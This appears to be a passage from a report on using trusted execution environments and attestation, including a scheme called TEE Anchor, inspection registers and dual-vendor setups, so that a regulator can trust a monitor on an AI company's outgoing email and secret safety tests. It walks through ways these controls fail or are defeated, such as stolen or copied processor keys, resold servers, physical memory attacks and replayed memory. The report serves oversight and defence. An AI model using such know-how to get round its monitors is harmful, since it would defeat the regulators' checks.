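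Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not use the TPM. Every processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation collects the identifiers of its own servers and signs a certificate for each. The regulator performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier matches one the organisation has certified. An attacker who steals a key from some other processor fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier.

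The check adds about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai compares this with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek and colleagues report a TPM takes to produce its evidence. A regulator who checks a monitor once an hour would hardly notice the difference, so the number of trusted parties is a better basis for choosing between them. TEE Anchor adds only one trusted party, the endorsing organisation.

Intel and AMD have related schemes, but each works only on the company's own processors. AMD can issue a signing key that identifies a particular cloud provider, though it intends this for registered providers. Intel's scheme is open to other owners. TEE Anchor works with Intel's and AMD's TEEs and with Arm's design.

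These certificates all show who is responsible for a processor, but not whether that party is honest. If the audited company signs certificates for its own servers, the regulator learns only that the company has those servers, which was the original problem. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. TEE Anchor is therefore useful when an independent provider endorses the processor, but nearly useless when the developer does.

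Certificates can also go out of date. When a provider sells an old server, it has to revoke the certificate promptly, or the buyer can pass the server off as one in a guarded data centre. The company could also have copied a processor's keys if it had the processor for a week before the provider installed it. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant secrets when a server enters service, which some Intel processors allow.

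Evidence of where a server is and who owns it also doesn't protect against flaws that an attacker can exploit through software. Keeping a Milan-generation server behind a guarded door doesn't make it trustworthy, especially if the company rents the whole server and controls its software.

### Inspection and a second vendor

When the company owns its servers, someone independent has to inspect them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, keeps a public register that links processor identifiers to physical locations. Sakurai reports that the alliance's members may visit a machine in person or attach electronic tags that reveal tampering, and that a majority of members must approve each new entry. The regulator then relies on a majority of the members being honest rather than trusting a single owner.

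An inspection shows the state of a server on one day. To rely on the result for longer, the regulator needs seals, cameras or repeat visits, and has to trust whoever is responsible for them. This would be expensive for every GPU in a large data centre, but it could be cheap for VeriMon, which may need only one or two ordinary servers. An independent host could keep those servers on its own premises, as long as every outgoing file has to pass through them. The company would then have no physical access to the monitor, although it would own all the machines that run bot.

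That arrangement works less well for checking which model customers are using. The model runs on the GPUs, so the regulator would have to protect or inspect those too, or accept weaker evidence about them.

Another idea is to run the monitor on TEEs from two vendors and allow an email to be sent only if both approve it. Suppose each TEE has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%, which matters for any secret that both machines hold. If each held a full copy of the mail password, an attacker would need to break only one of them. The mail server should instead require a separate signature from each machine. Running a safety test with secret questions on both vendors' hardware gives stronger evidence of the score, but it also gives an attacker two chances to steal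 the questions.

The Intel and AMD servers may not fail independently. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, so a company with physical access to both servers could attack both. The regulator would gain much more by also having different owners hold the two servers. Intel and AMD are also both American companies, so using both would do little for a foreign regulator worried about pressure from the US government.

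### Changing the memory encryption

Better memory encryption would not require trusting anyone new. Sakurai attributes the recent physical attacks largely to deterministic encryption, where the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form until the key changes. This leaks information to anyone who can watch the memory over time. An older Intel TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted attacks of this kind, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Restoring that protection would require new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

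Intel's check codes are available on some server processors and offer some protection against attacks that redirect memory. They can't detect an attacker who restores an old block of memory together with its old code, because that code was valid when the processor wrote it. To prevent this, the processor must keep a record of which version is current where the attacker can't reach it.

Programmers can also use software to make up for some of the weakness. Intel suggests mixing a fresh random value into sensitive data each time a program writes it, so that the encrypted form changes even when the data doesn't. This takes extra memory, and The Hacker News describes software countermeasures in general as likely to be expensive. That might be acceptable for a small item such as the monitor's private key. The method wouldn't protect the table of approvals, because random values make data harder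 to read but don't stop anyone from replacing it.
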